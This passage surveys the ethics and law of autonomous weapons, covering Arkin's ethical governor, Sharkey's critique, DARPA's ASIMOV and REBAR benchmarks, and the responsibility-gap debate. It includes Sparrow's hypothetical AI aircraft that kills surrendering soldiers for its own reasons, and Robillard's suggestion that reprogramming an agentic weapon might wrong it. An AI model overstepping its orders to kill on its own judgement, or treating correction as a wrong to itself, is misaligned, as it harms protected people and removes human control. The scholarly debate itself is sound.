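The prohibition applies if the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Both are true, so *F* is true, "not *F*" is false, and the whole condition fails. The governor blocks the attack without needing to check the obligations or estimate the damage, and reports the rule responsible to the planning software.

Many people would agree with this result, but the rule behind it is crude. It does not depend on whether relatives or children are standing among the soldiers. If the same mourners gathered in the kill zone but away from any landmark, the rule would not protect them. As coded, it would also stop the drone from attacking soldiers firing mortars from between the graves, even though using a place for military purposes can make it a lawful target.

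A second scenario tests the damage estimate. An enemy convoy stops with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy, and an obligation requires the robot to attack enemy convoys. The governor rejects release points that would damage the hospital or the apartments, then finds one for a 500-pound bomb that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi. The people who wrote the table had already decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable in an attack on a small convoy.

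### Guilt and responsibility

The governor acts before an attack. Arkin designed another component, the ethical adaptor, to change the robot's behaviour afterwards. It stores a number called *V*guilt, which goes up when an attack causes more harm than the robot had estimated. Sharkey reproduces the rule for what happens when the number gets too high:

IF *V*guilt > *Max*guilt THEN *P*l-ethical = ∅

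*P*l-ethical is the set of lethal actions open to the robot, and ∅ is the empty set. Once "guilt" passes the maximum, the robot can no longer use its weapons. The adaptor might prevent a faulty robot from repeating a mistake, but it does not protect the first victims. According to Sharkey, it also relies on people to report violations. If a strike kills a family and nobody reports it, the "guilt" value stays the same.

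*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes another part of the system, a responsibility advisor designed to work before a mission. It shows the operator what the robot must and must not do, and the operator has to accept responsibility before the robot can use lethal force. A person with the right authority can also override the governor by deactivating a constraint.

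In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner argued that such safeguards are also needed outside war, in robots that look after children or elderly people. Arkin told Robohub that the logic in his work was fairly simple because the rules it had to represent were often so explicit.

### What the governor cannot establish

In the cemetery scenario, the governor had to be told that the group were enemy soldiers. Sharkey called the software a "back-end system" because it relied entirely on information from other systems, some of which nobody had yet built. He wrote that by itself it could not tell a granny in a wheelchair from a tank. He also argued that robots lacked the sensors, the definition of a civilian and the common sense needed to supply that information.

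The prototype governor contained a small logic interpreter that drew conclusions from the statements it received, so Sharkey overstated his case when he wrote that it had no inference engine. But the governor could draw a valid conclusion from a false statement and still permit an attack on the wrong person. If the recognition system confidently labeled a farmer as a combatant, the governor would apply its rules for combatants to the farmer.

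The same problem affected how others used Arkin's work. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, cited it as an ambitious effort to address both distinction and proportionality. Sharkey replied that Arkin discussed both but was not researching either.

This is a little unfair on proportionality, since the prototype did estimate collateral damage. Sharkey called one proportionality problem easy and another hard. The easy one is to choose and aim a weapon so that it does less damage, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". The hard one is to decide whether the military advantage justifies any civilian deaths at all. Arkin's estimator tackled the easy problem but looked up the answer to the hard one in the table.

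### The words "guilt" and "humane"

Sharkey also objected to Arkin's vocabulary. He borrowed the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had criticized AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. Such names describe what a programmer hopes the code will do, and may mislead the programmer most of all. McDermott suggested using a name like G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone still believed that the code understood anything.

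Sharkey applied this test to *V*guilt. A guilty person knows he failed in a duty, but the robot has a number that disables its weapons when it reaches a certain value, so "weapons disabler" would be an accurate name. Arkin had also written that a robot bound by the laws of war would show compassion for civilians and the wounded. Sharkey compared this to calling his refrigerator compassionate because it had never stopped his children from getting food.

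Sharkey called words like "humane" Trojan horses because they bring in other human qualities unnoticed. Someone who accepts that a robot is "humane" may then assume it can show mercy. He worried that lawmakers and generals would approve autonomous weapons because they believed the machines could reason morally.

People tend to mistakenly attribute human qualities to robots, even when nobody is claiming that the robots are ethical. Sharkey cites reports of soldiers who took their remotely controlled bomb-disposal robots fishing and put rods in their grippers. In the 1990s, the roboticist Mark Tilden tested a many-legged machine that cleared mines by stamping on them, losing a leg each time. A US colonel stopped the test because he found it inhumane. Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command later praised robots because they do not get hungry, feel afraid or forget orders, but Sharkey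 pointed out that the same is true of landmines and washing machines.

But Arkin's hypothesis does not depend on these words. If we rename guilt G0034 and replace "more humane" with "fewer unlawful killings", we can still ask whether robots with a governor would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Sharkey's criticism of the language shows that the software does not give a robot a conscience, but he needs his separate argument about recognizing civilians to show that the robot would kill more of them.

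### Ethical robots or ethical use of robots

In the same dispute, Sharkey used the example of a care-home thermostat to argue that a robot bound by rules shows only the operational morality of the people who use it and has no functional morality of its own.

The Defense Science Board, an official US advisory body, shared his concern. In a July 2012 report that Sharkey quotes, the Board discussed Arkin's work and warned that treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement". Still, most of Arkin's architecture could be useful without functional morality. Commanders could treat the governor as a safety lock and remain responsible for setting it, much as the authorities did with the thermostat. This would not settle whether following rules can ever amount to moral judgement.

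A recent project at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, focuses on operational morality. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes software that presents users with a tactical situation, has them choose how they would use autonomous weapons alongside human teams, and scores the ethics of their decision. The cadets who worked on it wanted commanders to understand what such weapons can and cannot do, and to remain moral agents when using them.

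### Arkin's answers

Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged that accurate target discrimination was a major assumption of their research. They said the architecture was meant to act ethically on target information from another system, and they believed accurate discrimination would eventually be possible. Until then, the certainty threshold offered some protection by preventing the robot from firing when its certainty about a target was too low. But a recognition system can assign high certainty to a wrong identification, in which case the threshold offers no protection.

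He also used "autonomy" narrowly. In a later chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he wrote that to a roboticist the word means delegating decisions to a machine that a human has programmed in advance. People would still give the robot its mission, and it could use lethal force only in support of that mission. The charge that he thought robots had free will is therefore mistaken, though his definition is hard to reconcile with his talk of guilt and compassion.

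Arkin and Sharkey were closer on policy than their exchanges suggest. Sharkey wanted a ban. Arkin supported a moratorium on deployment while researchers studied whether the technology could reduce civilian casualties, and he did not rule out a ban if it could not. They disagreed mainly about whether the research was worth doing. Arkin thought a ban might prevent a technology that would save civilians, while Sharkey thought that promising such a technology would make it easier for armies to deploy weapons that could not protect civilians.

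The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* reported that a US official told UN talks in 2026 that human judgement and control in war "are often flawed, even when legally compliant". The official was arguing against standards that would stigmatize innovation. Arkin had started from the same observation but used it to argue for a moratorium and further research.

### ASIMOV, the later official attempt

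DARPA returned to the subject in January 2024 with Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), a programme named after Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics. Its researchers are trying to measure how well a robot follows ethical rules, whereas Arkin tried to build a robot that followed them. DARPA (2024) stressed that the programme does not build weapons or design algorithms for autonomous systems.

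DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), the call for proposals, asked for two measurements: how ethically difficult a situation is, and how ready an autonomous weapon is to operate in it. Contractors had to break down the Defense Department's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things that a test can observe. They would then run weapon software through large numbers of simulated scenarios. DARPA planned two phases of 12 months each and set targets for the tests themselves:

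| Measure | Meaning | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the test can assess accurately | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials that return the correct level despite small variations | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far developers can cut the test's inputs while keeping 90% of phase 1 coverage | None | To be decided |

These figures describe the quality of the test. A benchmark with 95% coverage could still give every weapon a failing mark.

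Seven contractors received awards, including Lockheed Martin, Kitware and the University of New South Wales. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing to do* reported that another, CoVar, had a contract worth $8 million. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the effort "wildly aspirational" and admitted that nobody knew whether it was possible.

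Two of Arkin's difficulties reappear in the design. DARPA wanted to measure how a weapon reasons about an ethically complex attack, and explicitly gave less importance to how well it detects and recognizes objects, so a high score for reasoning would leave Sharkey's objection about false inputs unresolved. DARPA also refers to the "ethical ability" of autonomous systems, although several of its principles concern people. Its example for "equitable" is that developers took deliberate steps to minimize bias, which nobody can establish by watching a simulated drone.

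*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) also makes Arkin's assumption. It proposes a way to weigh ethical considerations in the decisions of a simulated autonomous weapon. The weapon in its example has a trusted system that recognizes targets and provides reliable scores for proportionality.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark funded by DARPA, was a more revealing test. The paper does not name ASIMOV, but it uses the programme's terms, and several of the paper's researchers work for Kitware. It breaks the five principles down into 135 observable items, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. For each item, the benchmark reports a difficulty score and a "confidence" score, the share of attempts that succeeded.

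Readers need to consider the score and the confidence figure together, because failing an item can raise the score. In one worked example, a system passes three items with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. Its score is 30, the lowest of the three, with 100% confidence. On the next run it fails the easiest item. Its score rises to 50, because only the items it passed count, while its confidence drops to about 67%.

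Diller and colleagues used the benchmark on a simulated drone that searched for military targets, such as a mobile radar, and marked them. They varied the direction of approach, the concealment, and the number and closeness of civilians across 215 configurations. The drone was good at classifying civilians and enemies, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets despite nearby civilians, even in configurations with low ethical difficulty. The researchers concluded that it should not be deployed where civilians were likely to be present.

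The drone's classifier worked, but the drone's software made too little use of its output. An explicit prohibition like those in Arkin's governor might have corrected this fault. The result is much weaker evidence about Sharkey's objection, because the test used computer-generated scenes. DARPA accepted that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce what sensors pick up in the real world. Diller and colleagues added that simulation cannot measure how reliable a weapon's physical kill switch is, or how well the weapon resists tampering.

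## The claim that robots cannot tell civilians from combatants, 2007 to 2013

Arkin's ethical governor relied on another system to identify combatants. By the late 2000s, Sharkey was arguing that no such system existed, and that armies could not count on anyone ever building one. In 2012, he claimed that armed autonomous robots cannot discriminate between combatants and people who are immune from attack "in a way that would satisfy the principle of distinction". He counted civilians as immune, along with soldiers who are wounded, have surrendered or are mentally ill.

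He accepted that some weapons could discriminate in a weak sense. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that dives into radars, can distinguish a friendly radar from others, but it cannot detect whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. The example is slightly awkward for a claim about distinction, because an enemy's military radar may be a lawful target in both places. The difference is how many children the explosion would kill, and the Harpy has no information about them.

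### Sensors, definitions and common sense

Sharkey thought robots lacked three things they would need to tell civilians from combatants, one of which was adequate sensing. A robot might have cameras, infrared and temperature sensors, sonar, lasers and ladar, which measures distance with laser light. He wrote that these could establish that something was a human, but not much else. Laboratories had programs that recognized still faces, and he accepted that armies might eventually use them to target particular individuals in limited circumstances. He doubted that such programs would be much use from the air, or against moving people in the confusion of battle. He pointed out that British teenagers beat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

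Robots also lacked a usable definition of a civilian. A computer can carry out any procedure that a programmer can specify in enough detail. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, imagined giving a robot the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot", which works only if the robot can establish who is a civilian. Sharkey wrote that the Geneva Conventions leave this to common sense, while Article 50 of Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as anyone outside certain categories, mainly members of armed forces and organized militias.

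A robot would have trouble identifying combatants because being one depends on facts a camera cannot see, such as membership of a force. The negative definition of a civilian is not the real obstacle, since a programmer can easily write "civilian = not combatant". A uniform is good evidence of membership, and Sharkey conceded that robots might raise much the same problems as ordinary bombing in a war where all combatants wore clearly marked uniforms. But he thought the whole point of using robots was to fight insurgents, who often look like everyone else.

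This part of his argument assumed that people would have to write the definition. Software can also learn a pattern from labelled examples, so it might manage without a written definition. Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggested starting with samples of lawful targets, such as people firing at the robot, and building up towards the general characteristics of targets not on the list. But someone would still have to label the examples correctly, and two men who look identical in a photograph can have a different legal status.

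Third, robots lacked common sense and awareness of the situation. A robot that could tell a uniform from a farmer's clothes would still not understand what people were doing. Humans work out what others intend and predict what they will do, often from subtle cues. Sharkey gave the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead.

These two examples raise different issues. The children are probably still civilians, so a robot that shot them would fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. The insurgents may well be lawful targets, even at a graveside. A soldier who holds fire there shows restraint the law does not require, and a robot that fired might still comply with the rule Sharkey was writing about.

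### What Sharkey expected, and by when

In 2012, Sharkey stated without qualification that robots lacked all three components. He thought machines might move towards some limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within the next fifty years. But he suspected that human-level discrimination, with common sense and battlefield awareness, "may be computationally intractable", meaning that no practical amount of computing would be enough.

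So he gave no date for when robots would match soldiers, and the fifty years should not be read as one. He also did not prove that they never would, and wrote in a footnote that, as a scientist, he could not exclude a "black swan" event that would change his mind. His firm conclusion was that nobody could rely on machines ever applying distinction as well as soldiers do, so plans to protect civilians should not depend on it.

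Three years earlier, Sharkey had predicted that robots used in war over the next 25 years would at best be like the BLU-108, an existing American munition. The BLU-108 parachutes towards the ground, fires a rocket that spins it upwards, and throws out four warheads. Each warhead has an infrared sensor that detects hot objects such as vehicles and a laser that measures their profile. It would destroy buses and cars if dropped on a town. Sharkey thought that only a person's judgement about where to drop it kept its use lawful.

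The BLU-108 covers only the ground within about 820 feet, whereas a mobile robot can travel as far as its fuel or battery allows. The US Air Force had also asked companies for small guided munitions that could find a moving target again after losing it. Sharkey worried that if a targeted truck overtook a school bus, the weapon might lock onto the bus instead.

### The two proportionality problems

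Even a robot that identified every person correctly would have to judge whether a strike was proportionate. Sharkey separated the easy problem of choosing a weapon from the hard one of deciding whether to strike at all. In Sharkey's example, an army wants to strike a target near a school with 200 children in it, and software might find a munition that would kill 50 of them instead of all 200. Somebody still has to decide whether the target is worth the deaths of 50 children, and whether those deaths would turn the local population against the army and so defeat the purpose of the strike.

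Uncertainty about a target makes it harder to weigh its military value against lives. Sharkey argued in 2009 that a commander must weight the value of a target by the probability that it is really there. The expected advantage is then roughly *p* × *V*, where *p* is that probability and *V* is the military value of hitting the target. No law defines a unit for *V* or sets how many lives a given value would justify, and the estimate of *p* may depend on an informant with a grudge. In 2002, CIA operators of a Predator drone mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden. Their missile killed three people, who according to later reports were local men scavenging for scrap metal.

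That error is a problem for Sharkey's conclusion that people must make such decisions, since people made this one. He acknowledged this. In his later paper, he quoted Colonel David Sullivan, an Air Force pilot, who asked how programmers would reproduce "that gut instinct or sixth sense". The drone's operators presumably had whatever instinct humans have, but it did not prevent the three men's deaths.

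### "Losing Humanity" and the campaign for a ban

Sharkey wanted governments to ban autonomous robots that target people, as they had banned other indiscriminate weapons. On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a pre-emptive ban on all "fully autonomous weapons". *Losing Humanity*, its report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, gave the weapons' inability to recognize civilians as a central reason for the ban.

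The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt quoted the report's main claims in order to dispute them in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). By his account, Human Rights Watch noted that many combatants no longer wear uniforms or insignia, so soldiers can identify them only by what they do and must judge their intentions. The organization denied that a machine would have the human qualities needed to do this. It added that an enemy could fool a robot by hiding weapons or exploiting the limits of its sensors. It also argued that proportionality takes more than balancing numbers, and that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the human psychology involved.

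Human Rights Watch went further than Sharkey in places. It called its findings an initial evaluation and wrote that robots "would appear to be incapable" of following the rules, but it also stated flatly that they would not be able to sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians. It thus predicted about every such weapon what Sharkey had suspected about the distant future. The report also argued that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would weaken the law as a deterrent.

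Sharkey gave reasons to act before the machines existed, which the factual claim alone did not justify. A robot can escape legal scrutiny during development because it is not a weapon until somebody arms it, and arming it later is fairly easy, as the Americans showed with the Predator in 2001. If one state gained a strong advantage from autonomous weapons, a state that was losing a war would be tempted to copy it, whether or not its robots could tell civilians from combatants. Sharkey's preferred models were the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which he thought had reduced the use of both weapons even though the United States, Russia and China had not signed them.

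In April 2013, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a coalition coordinated by the organization launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. In May, Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, called for national moratoria on such weapons. In November, 117 states agreed to hold an expert meeting on the subject under the CCW in 2014.

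### Battlefields without civilians

Schmitt, who headed the international law department at the US Naval War College but wrote in his own name, published his reply in February 2013. He accused Human Rights Watch of confusing unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it, while biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. The law prohibits a weapon as indiscriminate only if, given its intended use, nobody could direct it at lawful targets alone under any circumstances.

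A robot that cannot tell civilians from combatants could therefore still be lawful. An army could send it against a tank formation in a remote desert, or a navy could use it against warships far from shipping routes, because there would be no civilians to mistake for the enemy. Anderson and Waxman made the same point with the examples of submarines and missile defences, where machines mostly destroy other machines. They thought it was a mistake to start the legal debate with the most difficult setting, infantry fighting in a town.

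This argument refutes the claim that every autonomous weapon must break the law, and so refutes the most sweeping statements in *Losing Humanity*. It does not dispute Sharkey's factual claim, because it is about where someone could lawfully use a robot that cannot tell civilians from combatants. Sharkey had made much the same concession in 2009, when he wrote that if an army could confine robots to a "kill box", lawyers could treat their use like a bombing mission.

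Schmitt conceded in return that an autonomous weapon designed to attack people in cities must have sensors and software good enough to tell civilians from combatants. Without them, it is indiscriminate by nature and unlawful whatever its commander does. A weapon that cannot tell them apart and is meant for empty places must have limits on its range, area or time that keep it there. Sharkey worried most about a robot that hunts insurgents among civilians. He and Schmitt disagreed about what engineers might achieve with such a robot, but hardly at all about the law.

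Schmitt and Sharkey disagreed about whether armies would respect the limits, but Schmitt's own example gives reason for doubt. He argued that Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles were lawful weapons in the war of 1990–91 because Iraq could aim them at troops in the desert or at very large bases. Iraq repeatedly fired them at cities instead. Schmitt wrote that the unlawful use of lawful weapons is "far from rare", which is close to Sharkey's reason for wanting a ban.

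He also called a ban premature because no such weapons had "even left the drawing board". He meant systems without human supervision, but the Harpy already selected which radars to attack.

### Judging each weapon and each use

The lawyers preferred case-by-case judgement to a ban. Anderson and Waxman described a defence ministry lawyer who has to test what each system can do and decide where its use would be lawful. The same robot might be lawful to use at sea but not in a crowded town. They expected responsible states to begin with "hard rules" much stricter than the law. For example, a weapon might have to hold fire, or ask an operator, whenever it detected any human within a set distance of its target. Such a rule avoids Sharkey's problem because the machine needs only to detect a human, which he agreed sensors might do.

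Holding fire near people also rules out most of the uses that made discrimination difficult, because a weapon restricted in this way cannot fight infantry. Anderson and Waxman admitted that engineers were "a long way off, even in basic conceptualizing," from a system that could judge proportionality in situations with many civilians. They did not dispute Sharkey's description of the technology at the time.

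Schmitt tried to answer the hard proportionality problem. The US military already had a procedure for estimating civilian casualties, which a machine could probably follow about as reliably as people did. He thought it unlikely that anyone would soon program a machine to assess military advantage well. Instead, people could set a very conservative limit on civilian harm for each kind of target, say *X* for a tank. The software could then raise the limit for many tanks together, or adjust it according to whether a tank was heading towards the front or away from it.

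Under this scheme a person answers the hard question in advance, as Arkin's team did when they filled in their table, but the answer can go out of date. Schmitt observed that destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, so a limit that was reasonable when it was set might later be too generous. He therefore wanted operators to be able to change it. This gives less protection the longer the weapon operates without contact with them.

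Schmitt thought the key to the controversy was one of the required precautions, choosing the least harmful means of attack. Using an autonomous weapon is unlawful if a weapon under human control would achieve the same goal with less civilian harm and no significant risk to its operator. If Sharkey was right about the facts, this rule would already keep robots out of most towns whenever a remotely piloted drone was available. But the exception for risk to the operator matters a great deal if the alternative is to send in soldiers, and Schmitt acknowledged that the rule has "a fair degree of elasticity".

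The same rule gave opponents of a ban their most direct argument. A writer at Lawfare, an American site on national security law, warned that a ban could erode distinction and proportionality. Schmitt explained that if an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than a human-controlled weapon that is also lawful to use, a ban would leave the army free to use the more harmful one. The argument is valid, but it depends on the robot killing fewer civilians, and neither side had measurements to settle that in 2013.

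Legal reviews would not settle the question either. They generally cover whether a weapon is lawful in its intended use, and the commander who sends it out must still judge proportionality and take precautions. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review new weapons under Article 36, and Schmitt argued that customary law requires every state to review a weapon before using it. He also said that significant modifications require another review, which partly answers Sharkey's worry about robots that are armed later.

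### "Never", and the mistakes people make

Anderson and Waxman treated the claim that machines will never satisfy the law as a prediction about technology, and found no basis for it. They argued that research on autonomous decision-making was young, and that it was wrong to rule out weapons that might one day reduce the danger to civilians. They accepted that machines might never meet the legal standard.

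This is a good reply to anyone who was certain that such weapons would never comply. *Losing Humanity* comes close to that certainty in places, and *Beyond the Ban*, a later article on the same dispute, describes "techno-pessimists" who hold that view. The reply is weaker against Sharkey, who had only stated a suspicion. A short record of research is also a poor basis for expecting success. If nobody can know whether the technology will arrive, the question is what to do in the meantime, and scholars still disagree about that. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) doubted that he and his critics would ever agree about the potential of these weapons.

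The lawyers also pointed out that people make terrible mistakes. Schmitt gave two examples. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed that it was climbing. In 1994, American fighter pilots flew close enough to look at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, but mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down.

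These cases show that having a person in the loop does not guarantee that civilians will be told from combatants, and that it would be unfair to demand perfection from a machine. Schmitt was right that the law requires an attacker to be reasonable, not infallible. He also noted that armies already fire missiles at aircraft beyond visual range, where nobody can read the pilot's intentions, and that enemies have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries without making human-operated weapons unlawful.

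But the two disasters do not show that an autonomous weapon would have done better. The *Vincennes*'s computers correctly measured that the aircraft was climbing, but a military aircraft could also have been climbing. The pilots who shot down the Black Hawks mistook friends for enemies, so their error had nothing to do with recognizing civilians. To refute the claim that robots are worse than soldiers, Schmitt would have needed error rates for both in the same conditions, not just examples of human failure.

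### A farmer carrying a rifle

A farmer might take a rifle when he goes to his goats at dawn, in a valley where insurgents carry similar rifles and wear similar clothes. A robot would detect an adult with a weapon in either case.

Schmitt suggested that a robot could calculate the likelihood that someone is a lawful target. Signs that the person was a child would lower it, and a weapon in his hands would raise it. How far a rifle should raise it depends on how many civilians carry one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the valley has 50 insurgents, all armed, and 1,000 civilian men, and that the robot never mistakes a stick for a rifle:

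| Civilian men who carry rifles | Armed men in the valley | Chance that an armed man is an insurgent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 83% |
| 10% | 150 | 33% |
| 50% | 550 | 9% |

All three rows assume the robot has perfect sensors. In the last row, a robot that shot every armed man would kill ten civilians for each insurgent. Better cameras would not help, because the robot lacks information about local life. Sharkey's point about common sense therefore holds even if engineers solve sensing.

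Schmitt read the legal presumption of civilian status as forbidding an attack when doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. He thought more doubt was acceptable in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area. Someone would have to turn this standard into a numerical threshold before a robot's mission. Schmitt conceded that it would be difficult to choose the threshold and to create an algorithm that measured doubt precisely and took account of the particular situation.

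A simpler robot might shoot only at people who shoot at it. It would spare the farmer, but also any insurgent who walked past with his rifle on his shoulder. A robot that reacts only to gunfire may also be unable to detect the family behind the gunman. Anderson and Waxman expected someone to build and sell such a weapon for use in cities, and warned that weapons like this are much easier to make than lawful ones.

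A soldier could call out to the farmer, or watch him long enough to see that he was herding goats. The soldier could also panic and shoot. The argument that some battlefields have no civilians does not apply in this valley, and a commander cannot tell from the fact that soldiers sometimes shoot farmers whether the robot would shoot more of them. The case-by-case approach offers the clearest rule, which is that he must not send the robot there unless he has good evidence that it can cope with armed civilians.

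### A wounded soldier who still holds his rifle

A soldier in full uniform might lie behind a wall with a bullet in his stomach and a rifle in his hand. He clearly belongs to the enemy's army. He is hors de combat if the wound has left him unable to defend himself and he does nothing hostile, but he is a lawful target if he can still aim and is waiting for someone to come round the wall.

To an infrared camera, a soldier lying beside his rifle looks the same whether he is wounded or still able to fight. His uniform identifies him as a combatant, which was hard to establish in the farmer's case, but it does not show whether he can still fight. Neither does the rifle, which Schmitt treated as a sign that someone is a combatant. The presumption in favour of civilians does not apply to him either. A medic might notice his breathing, the blood or a slack hand, but Sharkey listed recognising wounded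 and surrendering soldiers among the things robots' sensors could not do.

Wounded soldiers are also a problem for the argument from empty battlefields. There may be no civilian within a hundred miles of Schmitt's tank formation, but the tanks have crews. A man who crawls out of a burning tank, too badly hurt to fight, has the same protection in the desert as he would in a city. A weapon that attacks only vehicles might not target him once he is clear of the tank, but one that attacks people needs some way to recognize that he can no longer fight, even where there are no civilians. The argument works best for missiles and other targets with nobody inside.

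Anderson and Waxman's hard rule would protect the wounded man behind the wall if the robot detected him, because it would hold fire near any human. The rule would also stop the robot from attacking his unwounded comrades. Arkin observed that a robot does not need to protect its own life, so a less drastic solution is for commanders to have it watch the man and fire only if he raised the rifle. Schmitt likewise expected sensors to observe a potential target for long periods before an attack. Waiting would save many wounded men without requiring the robot to diagnose them. The added risk to the robot would matter little, but soldiers advancing beside it could be killed if the man turned out to be unhurt.

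## Killing without conscience, the moral arguments from 2007 on

A robot that could recognize the farmer as a civilian and tell that the wounded soldier was out of the fight would meet most of Sharkey's objections, but many people would still not want it to decide whom to kill. Christof Heyns, the UN investigator, took up this case in his 2013 report. He asked whether it would be inherently wrong to let robots decide whom to kill and when, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. His question covered enemy soldiers as well as civilians. He wrote that if such decisions were wrong in principle, no level of technical competence could justify them.

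### Whom to put on trial

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not mistaken them for anyone else. It has reasons of its own: perhaps guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it wants revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asked whom a court should try instead, and argued as follows:

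1. It is wrong to use a weapon if we typically cannot hold anyone fairly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon really makes its own decisions, we cannot fairly hold its programmers, its commander or the machine itself responsible for them.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow thought that taking responsibility for an enemy's death was the least respect we owe him, and that without it we treat him like vermin. The dead man's relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because prosecutors cannot enforce the laws of war if they cannot identify a culprit.

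Sparrow then considered who might be to blame. If the programmers warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. A system that learns from experience may also do things its programmers could neither predict nor control. He compared blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow thought that a machine that truly chose its own targets would be different, because the officer's orders would influence what it did without determining it. The officer might then be punished for decisions he did not control.

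An army could dock the machine's wages, lock it up or destroy it. Sparrow argued that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that meant we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a person. Its death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it in a soldier's place. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this part of the argument and defends the idea of punishing machines.

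Sparrow's best comparison is between autonomous weapons and child soldiers. Children make their own choices, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but the children understand too little to be blamed for what they do. He expected the same to be true of autonomous weapons for the foreseeable future. Writers now call the result a responsibility gap.

Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than its popularity suggests. It concerns machines that act on something like beliefs, desires and values and revise them as they learn. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 resembled other long-range weapons that can go astray. Existing theories of blame are enough to handle a case such as a Harpy diving into the wrong radar.

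### What a commander controls

Most replies to Sparrow concern the commander. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepted that people are responsible only for what they control. He proposed that a commander controls an outcome if he can give an order with which the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation and without which it would occur in none.

Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets without contacting him again, and the drone bombs a truck. He did not control the bombing of that truck, because in slightly different circumstances the drone would have attacked another target or none. But he did control whether the drone was in the region, and therefore whether the people there risked being bombed. Himmelreich calls this risk a probabilistic outcome and argues that the commander can be responsible for it.

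Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who has two victims at his mercy and uses a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but that hardly excuses him. Because the killer has bad intentions, Himmelreich adds a second case in which nobody does. The leader of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a rescuer die. The leader has to explain why he took the risk, and may owe the families an apology. Whether he is also to blame depends on what he knew and how carefully he decided.

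Himmelreich's argument works well for a weapon that makes mistakes at a rate its user can discover. In his main example, a drone wrongly identifies surrendering soldiers as legitimate targets, so it is reasonable to ask the commander what he knew about its errors. The argument fits Sparrow's aircraft less easily, because Sparrow stipulated that the aircraft knew the soldiers were surrendering. A careful commander who had no reason to expect a deliberate massacre can explain why he launched the aircraft, but he cannot tell the relatives why it killed the soldiers. However, the argument leaves this gap only for a kind of machine that no army has.

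Michael Robillard denies that even Sparrow's machine would create a responsibility gap. In his view, a weapon either is a moral agent or it isn't. If it isn't, the people involved are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other equipment failure. If the weapon is a moral agent, it is itself responsible, in proportion to its autonomy. It might then also have rights, and reprogramming it or making it fight our wars could be a serious wrong.

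Children don't fit this either-or, since they have some agency and some responsibility. But the comparison helps Sparrow less than he hoped, because we blame adults for sending children into battle whether or not those adults controlled each shot. A reader who commented on Robillard's post raised the more practical objection that even if somebody is always responsible in principle, investigators may be unable to work out who, because many people contributed to the training data, software and orders behind the decision.

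### Command responsibility

Under military law, as Heyns summarized it for the United Nations, a commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known that the subordinate planned it, and failed to prevent it or punish the culprit afterwards. This doctrine fits robots badly because a robot does not plan crimes in the ordinary sense, a commander cannot usefully punish it, and he may not understand its programming well enough to know what it might do.

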